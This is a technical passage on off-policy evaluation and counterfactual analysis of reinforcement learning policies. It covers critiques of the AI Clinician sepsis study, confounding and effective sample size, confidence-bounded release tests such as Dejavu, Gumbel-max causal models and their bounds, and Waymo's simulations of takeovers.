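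On 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States, the median estimated value was 84.5 for the chosen policy, known as the AI Clinician, and 56.9 for the doctors. A value of 84.5 implies a death rate of roughly 8% or less, about half the 16.4% in the records. The death rate was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician recommended.

The researchers avoided weights of zero by evaluating a softened policy that picked the recommended treatment 99% of the time and one of the other 24 combinations 1% of the time. This kept every patient in the calculation, but many had very small weights. If the 24 alternatives are equally likely, one disagreement with the doctor reduces a patient's weight by a factor of about 2,400, other things being equal.

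### How few patients the estimates used

Earlier in 2018, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, by Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, tested these estimators on a similar policy trained on the same Boston database. Three of the AI Clinician's developers were co-authors. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 received exactly the treatments that the learned policy recommended. Their stays averaged 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

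Estimates based on so few patients can be badly wrong. Unweighted methods gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A weighted method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others, because the only patients who matched it were well enough to need neither.

Gottesman and colleagues also found that comparing mortality with the gap between given and recommended doses is an unreliable way to evaluate a policy. Deaths were lowest where the gap was smallest, as in the AI Clinician study, but a random policy and a policy of no treatment produced similar curves. Sicker patients receive larger doses, and most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph, so the patients with large gaps were mainly those who were already very ill.

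In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that the AI Clinician's published results had the same warning sign, with giving no drugs scoring higher than the doctors did in most of the 500 models. They argued that a policy could score well by disagreeing with doctors about the hardest cases, because deaths in those cases would then barely count against it. When they rebuilt the method, their agent recommended no treatment for hours while one patient's blood pressure was dangerously low.

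Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued that the same bias did not explain their result, because the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that one patient's chart proves little.

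These objections make the rebuilt agent weaker evidence about the original, but they don't show that the patients who dominated the original estimate were typical. Komorowski and colleagues noted that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the recommended treatment. Yet even if half of doctors chose it at every step, only one 13-step record in 8,192 would match the recommendations throughout. Both sides agreed that the system was not ready to treat patients.

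### What the records leave out

A larger database would increase the effective sample size but would not correct for confounding, which occurs when something missing from the records influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Suppose a drug reduces everyone's risk of death by ten percentage points. Doctors treat the patients who look worst more often, but they don't record how sick each patient looks.

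| Patients | Treated | Deaths if treated | Deaths if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 who look very ill | 80 | 50% | 60% |
| 100 who look less ill | 20 | 10% | 20% |
| All, as the records show them | 100 | 42% | 28% |

Off-policy evaluation would estimate mortality at 28% if nobody is treated and 42% if everybody is, but the true figures are 40% and 30%. Data from a million more patients would make the estimates more precise without correcting them. Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can establish that the records contain every confounder, so researchers have to ask the doctors what they based their decisions on.

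In a simulator, researchers can hide information and then check the estimates. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag on simulated sepsis patients. Off-policy estimates overrated a policy that performed poorly when the researchers ran it. They used a method called Gumbel-max to reconstruct individual patients' outcomes, which helped show why the estimates were too high. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) used the same simulator to test a method designed for hidden confounding, and in a quarter of cases concealed whether the patient had diabetes.

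With real patients, researchers can at least calculate how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. *ABC’S of AI* discusses OVISS, a 2025 study of a reinforcement learning model that chose when to start vasopressin, a vasopressor, in septic shock. Based on more than 14,000 patients, the study projected an odds ratio for death of 0.81 if doctors had followed the model. Because death is common in this group, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio, which is 0.9, or 1.11 when inverted. The E-value is then

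E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor associated with both treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could account for the whole benefit. How ill a patient looks could easily be that strongly associated with both, unless the recorded measurements already capture most of it.

### Sepsis research in 2025 and 2026

Effective samples are still small. *Smart Imitator* compares seven learned sepsis policies, whose effective sample sizes range from 80 to 1,266, against 37,915 for the clinicians. The best policy has an estimated mortality of 11.87%, compared with 21.36% for the clinicians, and a stated spread of only 0.01 percentage points. This policy's effective sample size is 860, and even a direct count of deaths among that many patients would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so the stated spread can't include the sampling error. Four of the seven policies also have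 a lower estimated value than the clinicians, which makes them look worse, but a lower estimated mortality, which makes them look better.

The four-hour steps also introduce error. Jeter and colleagues warned that if a patient's blood pressure drops and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one step, the summary may show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) measured a similar effect in real insulin records. When a glucose reading and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same interval, the processed data reversed their apparent order more than 70% of the time.

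They then trained agents on data from 30 simulated patients with diabetes and ran the agents on the simulated patients to measure their true returns. Every agent trained on four-hour steps did worse than the policy that had generated the data. Fitted Q evaluation on data summarised in two-hour or four-hour steps predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the agents achieved, but its predictions on the original data were reasonably accurate. The size of the error may differ for sepsis, but the study shows that an evaluation can share the flaws of the training data.

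Sun and Tang (2026), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, got the best overall results with steps of one or two hours. But shorter steps make the horizon problem worse. A 52-hour stay has 13 decisions with four-hour steps and 52 with one-hour steps. If a doctor and the candidate policy agreed 90% of the time at each step, a quarter of records would match at every step with four-hour steps, compared with 0.4% with one-hour steps.

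Other recent papers question the evaluation methods. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) says that the lack of a standard procedure may have led to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that fitted Q evaluation can miss agents that imitate unsafe treatment. Trials with patients would settle many of these questions, but they are rare. Of 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 45 evaluated their policies only on past records and three ran a prospective trial in humans.

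### Releasing a candidate only if a confidence bound allows it

As with failure rates, a release decision should use a confidence limit instead of the estimate itself. In 2015, Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed a way to do this with off-policy evaluation, called high-confidence policy improvement:

1. Divide the records made under the current policy into two parts.
2. Use one part to choose a candidate.
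3. Use the other part to calculate a value that the candidate's true performance exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Release the candidate if that value is above a chosen threshold, such as the current policy's performance. Otherwise, keep the current policy.

Separating the records prevents a candidate from passing because it happened to suit the patients used to choose it. The simplest limit comes from Hoeffding's inequality:

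V ≥ V̂ − b√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Here b is the largest possible weighted outcome. Suppose the current survival rate is 70% and the estimate for the candidate is 80%, based on 10,000 records. At 95% confidence, the lower limit is 77.6% if no weight exceeds 2, so the hospital could adopt the candidate. If weights can reach 10, the limit is 67.8%, so the hospital would keep its current policy. A candidate that differs more from current practice therefore needs more evidence.

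Thomas and colleagues used a tighter bound that cuts off very large weights. Cutting them off is safe for a lower limit on survival, because reducing a weight can only reduce the estimate. The guarantee depends on the assumptions of importance sampling, so it doesn't protect against confounding. It also covers only a single test, so testing several candidates in turn weakens it.

### Dejavu

*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called Dejavu. It is for developers who train candidate policies in a simulator while a safe policy runs the real system, called production. A candidate controls nothing in production until it passes a test on the safe policy's records.

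Each step t of a run has a cost c_t, such as 1 for entering a hazardous area, and a policy counts as safe if its expected discounted cost is no more than a limit ℓ. For each recorded run, the developers calculate what its cost contributes to the estimate for the candidate:

X = Σ_t γᵗ min(w_{0:t}, w_max) c_t

This is per-decision importance sampling with a cap, w_max, on the weights. The cap limits X to some maximum B. The developers then calculate a running score that starts at K₀ = 1:

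Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ [1 + λₙ(m − Xₙ/B)]

Here m is the cost limit divided by B, after subtracting an allowance for costs that arise after the recording ends. The score works like the money of a gambler who, before each run, bets an amount set by λₙ that the candidate's cost is below the limit. If the candidate is unsafe, the bets do not favour the gambler, and the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The developers release the candidate if the score reaches 1/α.

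The guarantee holds at every point in the sequence, so the developers can check the score after each batch of runs and stop as soon as the candidate passes. A test with a fixed number of runs does not allow this.

Dejavu covers an unlimited series of candidates by dividing a total error allowance into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. Each time a policy enters service, the next share becomes available for testing its possible successors. When a candidate passes, the part of the allowance used for its test carries over to later tests. If a candidate fails, the developers can reuse the same records to test the next one. The probability of ever releasing an unsafe policy is then at most the total allowance plus the probability that the initial policy was unsafe. In the experiments, these were 7.5% and 2.5%, so the bound was 10%.

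An inaccurate simulator does not weaken this guarantee, though it may produce candidates that need more data to pass or never pass. The guarantee does assume that:

- costs have a known maximum
- the weights never reach the cap
- nobody uses the current policy's production records or test results to train or choose the candidate
- the initial policy is safe, or has passed a test of its own
- the recorded runs are independent and production conditions do not change

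Dejavu also avoids two of the difficulties with hospital records. The current policy is software, so developers can read the exact probability of each choice it made. They can also record every input it used, which rules out hidden confounding.

Tangri and Calliess compared four methods on three tasks: a running robot with a speed limit, a robot avoiding hazards, and an agent crossing an icy grid. The production environment was also a simulation, with different physics from the one used for training. They repeated each experiment 20 times, and each time all the methods started with the same policy and faced the same production conditions.

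| Method | How it releases policies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dejavu | Trains in the simulator, then tests on production records | Met its safety guarantee and earned the most reward of the safe methods |
| High-confidence policy improvement | Trains on a fifth of the production records and tests on the rest | Safe, but barely improved |
| SPiDR | Trains in varied simulations with a penalty for uncertainty, without a release test | Safe, with less reward than Dejavu |
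| CPO | Trains directly in production | Earned the most reward, but often exceeded the cost limit |

The comparison with high-confidence policy improvement doesn't isolate the effect of the test, because Dejavu's candidates also had millions of steps of simulated training. SPiDR needed tuning for each production environment. Twenty repetitions are too few to verify a 10% limit closely, since zero violations in 20 would still be consistent with a violation rate of 14%.

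The results also show that some weights exceeded the cap, although the proof assumes that none do. Uncapped weights average exactly 1, but the capped weights averaged 0.80 for the running robot, 0.92 for the hazard task and 0.98 for the icy grid. Unlike in the survival example, capping is unsafe here, because it makes the candidate's cost look lower than it is. If the average were 0.80 at every step, the running robot's true cost could be as much as 20 above the estimate, while its limit was 5. The actual error was probably much smaller, because the policies' measured costs were consistent with the guarantee, but the proof does not cover these runs.

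Dejavu's main practical limitation is the amount of data it needs. The test would take about 430 runs of 1,000 steps for the running robot's first candidate, even if every recorded run had zero cost. A doubly robust estimate could reduce the noise, but Tangri and Calliess chose not to use one because it would triple the range of possible values, which also increases the data needed. The cost limit applies only to an average, so a policy could pass the test and still cause a rare disaster.

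## Computing what would have happened in a recorded case

Off-policy evaluation estimates averages, but to work out whether a particular pedestrian would have lived if the agent had been driving, a tester has to infer what the recording left out, such as how slippery the road was.

A structural causal model makes this possible by separating fixed rules from hidden noise:

S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t)

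A_t = π(S_t)

The state, action and policy are as before, and U_t is everything else that affects the next state. Once U_t is known, f leaves nothing to chance. Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps:

1. Abduction: infer the hidden noise from the record, replacing its usual distribution P(U) with P(U | record).
2. Action: replace the recorded policy with the candidate.
3. Prediction: run the equations again with the inferred noise.

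An ordinary simulation skips the first step and draws the noise from P(U), as if the accident had never happened.

### Inferring the road from the skid marks

A driver travelling at 15 metres per second sees a pedestrian 28 metres ahead, reacts after 1.2 seconds and hits them. The developers of a driving agent that reacts in 0.5 seconds want to know whether it would have stopped in time.

A standard simulation assumes that the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The agent travels 7.5 metres before braking and another 15²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 metres while braking. It stops in 23.6 metres, more than 4 metres short of the pedestrian.

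But the record doesn't fit that braking rate. The driver covered 18 metres before braking and then skidded for 10 metres. The car's data recorder shows an impact speed of 11.2 metres per second, so the actual braking rate was

(15² − 11.2²) / (2 × 10) = 5 metres per second squared

Inferring the friction is the abduction step. The tester then puts the agent in control and predicts the outcome again. With the inferred friction, the agent would need 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres to stop, so it would also hit the pedestrian.

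| Braking rate | Driver, reacting after 1.2 s | Agent, reacting after 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s², assumed | Hits at 9.2 m/s | Stops in 23.6 m |
| 5 m/s², inferred from the record | Hits at 11.2 m/s | Hits at 4.5 m/s |

The agent would not have prevented the collision, but its car would have hit with about a sixth of the kinetic energy. The developers could have noticed a warning sign in the first row, where the standard simulation doesn't reproduce the driver's own impact speed.

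An error in the impact speed can change the answer. If the true impact speed was 10.7 metres per second, the braking rate was 5.5 metres per second squared and the agent would only just have stopped in time. A careful tester therefore infers a range of braking rates and reports the share of that range in which the agent stops.

It also assumes that the road was equally slippery where the agent would have started braking, 10.5 metres before the driver did. There are no skid marks on that stretch to check this against. If only the last 10 metres were slippery and the earlier stretch allowed braking at 7 metres per second squared, the agent would have stopped about 2 metres short.

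### When only the starting situation is hidden

*Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* (Buesing, Weber and colleagues, 2018) used the same procedure to evaluate and train agents on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The researchers hid most of the board by making each tile look empty 90% of the time. They gave their model the true rules, so the hidden noise was mainly the layout of the level.

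The researchers estimated a policy's performance accurately by inferring each level from a full record of 50 moves by a random player, then letting the policy play the inferred levels. Importance sampling on the same records was off by more than 80%, because a random player behaves so differently from a trained one. Training a network to invent levels for the policy to play also gave large errors, because the network often invented levels that no player could solve.

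Buesing and colleagues also proved that if the model is correct, averaging over inferred scenarios gives the same expected result as simulating from scratch. The benefit in Sokoban therefore came from correcting an inaccurate model of which levels occur. Agents also did better after training on inferred levels than after training on invented levels or levels guessed from the first view of the board.

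Most developers would have less information. The network that inferred the levels was trained with access to the true boards, and outside games nobody supplies the exact rules. The researchers warn that faulty inference could lead developers to attribute bad luck to the agent's actions, which would make the alternatives look too good.

### Two causal models with the same probabilities

In the braking example, the function f comes from physics. Testers often have only transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. Even exact transition probabilities do not determine a counterfactual.

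Suppose that in a certain kind of emergency, policy A brakes and policy B swerves, and each collides 10% of the time. Here are two causal models of this, both using a hidden number U drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

- Model 1: A collides if U is below 0.1, and so does B.
- Model 2: A collides if U is below 0.1, and B collides if U is above 0.9.

In model 1, a low U might represent a slippery road, on which both manoeuvres fail. In model 2, braking fails on slippery roads and swerving fails when a cyclist is alongside. Suppose a recording shows A colliding, which means U was below 0.1. Under model 1, B would certainly have collided too, but under model 2, B would certainly have avoided the collision.

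Testing each policy in millions of real emergencies would not distinguish the models, because nobody can put both policies through the same emergency. A simulator can put both through the same one by reusing its random seed, but the result depends on how its programmers used the random numbers. Recording more about each case, such as the road surface and the position of every cyclist, helps because it leaves less of U hidden.

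### The Gumbel-max model

When the action and the outcome each have two possible values, a common way to choose between such models is to assume monotonicity. Under this assumption, a treatment that raises the survival rate never kills a patient who would have survived without it. In *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, Oberst and Sontag (2019) extended the idea to outcomes with any number of possible values. The table gives the probabilities from one of their examples, with medical labels added.

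| Outcome | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Dies | 25% | 0% |
| Worsens | 25% | 25% |
| Stays the same | 30% | 25% |
| Recovers | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a patient received treatment A and got worse, and we want to know what would have happened under B. One simple causal model divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals, one for each outcome in the order of the table, and the outcome is the one whose interval contains U. Under A, "worsens" covers 0.25 to 0.5, so U must lie in that range. Under B, the same range belongs to "stays the same", so the model implies that the patient would have stayed the same. Swapping the last two outcomes in the table leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the result under B to "recovers".

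The first answer is odd. Treatment B makes staying the same less likely and leaves worsening as likely as before, so why would this patient have switched from one to the other? Oberst and Sontag rule this out with a condition called counterfactual stability. Let p be the probabilities under the recorded action and p′ those under the alternative. If outcome i occurred, the counterfactual outcome can't be j when

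p′_i / p_i ≥ p′_j / p_j

The outcome can change only to one whose probability was multiplied by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. The factor is 1 for worsening, 0.83 for staying the same and 2.5 for recovering, so this patient would have either worsened anyway or recovered.

The Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It gives every outcome j its own noise term, g_j, and picks the outcome with the highest total:

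outcome = argmax over j of [log p_j + g_j], where g_j = −log(−log u_j)

Each u_j is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The transformation turns these numbers into Gumbel noise, which ensures that each outcome is selected with probability exactly p_j. In a counterfactual, the noise stays fixed and only the log probabilities change, so another outcome can replace the recorded one only if its log probability rose relative to the recorded outcome's.

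To sample the noise given the record, a tester can draw sets of g_j and keep those in which the recorded outcome wins. For this patient, that means discarding three draws out of four. A faster method uses the fact that the winning total has the same distribution whichever outcome wins:

1. Draw the winning total from a standard Gumbel distribution and assign it to the recorded outcome.
2. Draw the other outcomes' totals from their own distributions, cut off at the winning total.
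3. Subtract log p_j from each total to recover g_j.
4. Add log p′_j instead and see which outcome wins.

For the patient in the table, the result is "worsens" 77% of the time and "recovers" 23% of the time.

For a longer record, the tester repeats this at every time step. The counterfactual matches the record until the candidate policy chooses a different action. In a talk about the method, Oberst and Sontag describe a patient who receives antibiotics for an infection and has a reaction to the drug. The candidate would also have given antibiotics. A fresh simulation might show the infection clearing up, which would credit the candidate with luck that this patient didn't have. In the counterfactual, the reaction still happens, and the comparison begins with the candidate's next action.

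### A sepsis policy that looked better than it was

In the sepsis experiment mentioned earlier, Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with four vital signs: heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose. A patient died if three were abnormal at once, and went home when all four were normal and all treatment had stopped. About a fifth of the patients had diabetes, which made their glucose fluctuate more.

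The researchers designed the experiment to mislead the evaluation methods. They recorded 1,000 simulated patients treated by a nearly optimal policy that could see every variable, then deleted glucose and diabetes from the records. They used the remaining data to estimate transition probabilities and train a new policy. Weighted importance sampling and simulation with the estimated probabilities both rated the new policy above the old one, but it performed much worse than the old one in the full simulator.

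The average over counterfactuals was just as optimistic, because averaging counterfactuals reproduces the model's ordinary prediction, including its errors, as Buesing and colleagues proved. The individual cases were more useful. The researchers generated five counterfactuals per patient and sorted the patients by their actual outcome and the outcome the model predicted under the new policy. In about 10% of the records, the patient died but the model predicted that they would most likely have lived.

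A doctor could check those cases against the full charts. In Oberst and Sontag's case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and the model predicted a quick discharge. The model had learned that patients with three normal vital signs usually go home when treatment stops, which is true of most patients but not of those with abnormal glucose.

The counterfactuals were wrong, but they were useful because a reviewer could see why. To do so, the reviewer needed information that the model lacked. If nobody had measured glucose, the reviewer would have seen nothing wrong in the chart. Oberst and Sontag also knew what they had hidden, so the experiment doesn't show how often doctors would find a flaw that nobody had planted.

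### Bounds instead of a single answer

Oberst and Sontag acknowledged that data can't show that the Gumbel-max model is the right one. They left open whether any other model satisfies counterfactual stability when there are more than two outcomes. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) showed that other models do.

They also question counterfactual stability itself. In their example, 20% of untreated patients have a "bad" outcome, 30% a "better" one and 50% the "best". With treatment, the figures are 20%, 20% and 60%. Suppose an untreated patient had the "better" outcome, and doctors know the treatment never makes anyone worse. Counterfactual stability still allows "bad" as the outcome under treatment, because the probability of "better" fell while the probability of "bad" stayed the same. The Gumbel-max formula gives "bad" a probability of about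 6%.

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom and Maddison, 2021) proposes choosing the causal model by a measurable criterion, such as low variance in its estimates of treatment effects. This makes the estimates more precise, but they will still be wrong if the causal model is wrong.

Haugh and Singal instead search all the causal models that fit the known probabilities and report the lowest and highest answers. Their case study imagines a court asking whether a woman who died of breast cancer would have lived if her insurer had not refused to pay for mammograms. If she died soon after the refusal, the cancer was probably aggressive, and earlier screening is less likely to have saved her. The search can also include doctors' knowledge as a constraint, for example that a treatment never does harm.

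Such searches quickly become enormous. A complete causal model needs a noise value for every possible way of assigning a next state to each combination of state and action. With ten states and two actions, there are 10²⁰ of these. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that when the state contains everything relevant, simple formulas give the exact bounds. Without further assumptions, the chance of outcome j under the alternative action lies between

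max(0, (p′_j − (1 − p_i)) / p_i) and min(1, p′_j / p_i)

where i is the outcome that occurred. For the patient who worsened, the bounds on recovery are 0% and 100%, so the probabilities alone reveal nothing.

Lally and colleagues narrow the bounds by assuming counterfactual stability and a second property they call counterfactual monotonicity. Under monotonicity, seeing an outcome happen can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and seeing that a possible outcome didn't happen can't make it more likely. The patient could have recovered under A but didn't, so the chance that they would have recovered under B can't exceed the usual 50%.

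| Causal model | Chance that the patient would have recovered under B |
|---|---|
| Intervals in the order of the table | 0% |
| Intervals with the last two outcomes swapped | 100% |
| Gumbel-max | 23% |
| Any model with these probabilities | 0–100% |
| Any model that also satisfies counterfactual stability | 0–100% |
| Any model that satisfies both assumptions | 0–50% |

The second assumption is no more testable than the first, and it can exclude Gumbel-max. In a small example from the same paper, Gumbel-max gives a transition a probability of 65%, while the lower and upper bounds are both 60%. A tester who reports bounds should therefore state the assumptions used to compute them.

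The narrower the bounds, the more we can learn from a record about what would have happened. The average gap between the bounds was 8 percentage points in a simulated grid where moves were fairly reliable, 55 points when moves were much less reliable, and 14 points on the sepsis task.

Lally and colleagues then looked for the policy with the highest average reward under the least favourable causal model within the bounds. On the sepsis task, this policy's guaranteed reward averaged 1,660, compared with −85 for a policy chosen using Gumbel-max. The robust policy was bound to score higher because it was optimised for this measure, but the size of the gap shows how much can depend on an untestable choice of causal model. Computing the bounds was 4 to 251 times faster than sampling Gumbel noise.

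### The smallest change that would have helped

The 2025 bounds assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but in practice testers estimate them from limited data. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) replaces each probability with a confidence interval and derives bounds that cover both statistical and causal uncertainty. In one check, the true value of a policy was 333. With exact probabilities, the average bounds were 249 and 387. With estimates from 10,000 recorded runs, they widened to 183 and 398, and with a million runs they narrowed to 241 and 389.

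The method then finds the fewest action changes that would have raised the expected reward to a chosen level under every model within the bounds. In one grid run, the agent walked into a fire. Changing one action, so that it turned back towards the start, would have avoided the fire in most counterfactual runs, but none of them reached the goal. Changing two actions allowed more than 60% of the runs to reach it. The number of decisions at fault therefore depends on what the investigator thinks should have happened.

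Gumbel-max often gave too few changes. A developer who relied on it might fix one decision and conclude that this would have prevented the accident, even though other causal models that fit the data equally well imply otherwise. Even the robust result concerns only the expected reward, so it doesn't guarantee that this particular run would have ended well.

Counting changes works for a choice between a few actions, but an insulin pump can vary its dose continuously. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, measure the distance between two sequences of doses by adding up the relative changes:

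D = Σ |a_t − a′_t| / (|a_t| + δ)

The small constant δ prevents division by zero. The method searches for the doses closest to the recorded ones that would have earned a higher reward, meaning better control of blood glucose. It trains a second policy to maximise the reward minus λD, where λ sets the penalty for departing from the recorded doses.

In one example, a simulated patient received a dose of insulin every three minutes for an hour. The recorded doses earned a reward of 12.8. An alternative sequence at a distance of 1.13, equivalent to changing each dose by about 6%, earned 13.7. It also followed a fixed rule to give 0.03 units whenever glucose fell below 100 milligrams per decilitre. AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025) reports better alternatives in more than 50–80% of test cases across this task and a simulated moon landing.

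Dong and colleagues compared their method with rerunning the original policy. Where both found an improvement, the researchers checked whether the extra reward outweighed the extra change in doses. It did so in 67% of cases with one simulated patient and 86% with several. With the fixed-dose rule, it did so in 52% and 65%. Each test set had only 18 records.

The method uses no causal model. It starts each alternative from the recorded state but does not infer the hidden noise and hold it fixed. The researchers also generated ten alternatives per record and counted a success if any of them scored higher. If meals or sensor errors vary between runs, some of the improvement may be luck. An investigator could check this by running the new doses several more times.

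### Changing the traffic instead of the policy

Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, keep the policy fixed and change how other drivers behave. Before a learned policy takes control, their system copies the current traffic into a simulator. In each copy, one nearby car brakes or accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, or keeps its speed, without reacting to other traffic. The system simulates each copy for one second and calculates the share that end in a collision. If the share is above a threshold, a simple lane-following program drives instead.

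The researchers tested this on simulated motorway merging with a poor policy, which collided in 48% of runs and reached its goal in 32%. With a threshold of zero, the learned policy drove 76% of the time, the car reached its goal in 99.8% of runs, and there were no collisions. There were only 250 runs, so by the rule of three the collision rate could still be as high as 1.2%. The check also looks only one second ahead. A car travelling at 15 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes more than two seconds to stop, so a crash can already be unavoidable when the check detects no problem.

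The method tests how the policy would respond if other drivers did something unexpected, which is a question about intervention. Despite the paper's title, this is not a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, because nothing has happened yet, so there is no record from which to infer the noise.

### Rewinding past the last action

The decision that causes a run to fail may come several seconds before the failure, so Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CounterPlay*, look further back than the moment of failure. They started with a driving policy trained in simulation against copies of itself. Its most common failure was running out of time, usually because it kept giving way.

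To choose where to restart, they use the policy's own running estimate of its future reward, V. Within about six seconds before the failure, they take the highest estimate, V_max, and the estimate at the failure, V_f, and set a threshold halfway between them:

V_thr = V_max − 0.5(V_max − V_f)

The retry starts from the last saved moment when the estimate was at or above the threshold. If the estimate fell from 10 to 2 and the threshold was 6, that is the last saved moment when the estimate was at least 6.

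From there, the policy tries again in five driving styles, from cautious to aggressive, while the other cars react. As in paired tests of two policies, every version uses the same random numbers. These determine the actions by the interval method from the patient example, so a comparison can depend on the order in which the program lists the actions. A retry is selected only if the car completes its task and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road unless it would otherwise have done so by then. To guard against the effect of action order, the researchers run each selected retry again with new random numbers, and 88% pass. The policy learns to imitate the retries that pass.

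The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over eight kinds of traffic, on 1,000 tasks in which vehicles interact a lot. All the trained versions were allowed the same amount of extra simulation.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 58.5 |
| More of the original training | 58.7 |
| CounterPlay, same driving style on every retry | 59.8 |
| CounterPlay, restarting 1 second before the failure | 62.8 |
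| CounterPlay, restarting 3 seconds before | 65.2 |
| CounterPlay, restarting 5 seconds before | 64.6 |
| CounterPlay, restart chosen from the estimates | 66.6 |

Retrying in the same style barely helped, so most of the gain required driving differently from an earlier point. CounterPlay completed 46% of the runs in which the original policy had run out of time, while continuing the original training completed only 5%. The method is meant for training, but testers can also use the comparison of restart points to see how much the starting moment can affect whether a failure looks unavoidable.

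The safety results are less clear. The car caused a collision in 3.8% of runs with the original policy, 2.6% after CounterPlay and 2.2% after more of the original training. Skipping the rerun with new random numbers hardly changed the score, but raised CounterPlay's collision rate to 3.1%.

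## Re-running real crashes and human takeovers with an automated driver

When a safety driver takes over from an automated car, engineers simulate what the software would have done next. They can also reconstruct a crash between human drivers from police records and replace one of the drivers with the automated driver. Waymo has published detailed results from both.

Waymo's papers describe software that detects other road users, predicts their movements and plans a path, but they do not state how much of it the company trained by reinforcement learning. The simulations need only the software's outputs, so they would work the same way for a policy trained entirely by reinforcement learning. But such a policy might make different mistakes, so Waymo's success rates don't carry over to it.

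### What the car would have done without the takeover

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel, and 65,000 miles they drove up to September 2020 with nobody behind the wheel. All the roads had speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less.

For each takeover, the researchers followed these steps:

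1. Start the simulated car with its recorded position, speed and acceleration, feed the software the recorded sensor data, and simulate the next few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with a model of how a person would react, and check again.
4. If they still touch, estimate the severity from the speeds, the angle and what the car hit.

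The third step uses a model that gives each road user a response time and realistic limits on braking and steering. This prevents the false failures that occur when replayed traffic cannot react. Waymo fitted its models to recordings of human collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists.

Schwall and colleagues simulated human takeovers with the software version the car was running at the time. Waymo had already used these takeovers to improve later versions, so testing a later version on them would have been misleading.

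More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The table shows the rest, together with every contact that really happened, however slight.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Crossing or turning paths | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the stationary car | 1 | 2 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

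The researchers expected no injury from 30 of the 47 contacts. The other 17 had at least a 10% chance of causing a minor injury, and eight of those were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles. None reached the two higher severity classes.

The simulations greatly changed the mix of collisions that Waymo counted. In all 14 actual rear-end collisions, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's car, which an operator can do little to prevent. But operators prevented nearly all the collisions between crossing or turning vehicles, so without simulation Waymo would have counted one of these instead of 15.

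Each simulated contact depends on an assumption about how another person would have reacted. Late one night, a car in the wrong lane drove towards a Waymo car. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 miles per hour. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver would not have reacted, because the recorded driving suggested someone impaired or very tired. If that driver had swerved, there would have been no collision.

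The models also simulated only one response to each situation, although people's reaction times vary. Suppose the driver behind had to react within 1.5 seconds in each of 100 takeovers, and nine in ten drivers could do so. A model that always used a typical reaction time would predict no contacts, when about ten should be expected. Schwall and colleagues used single responses for simplicity and suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes instead.

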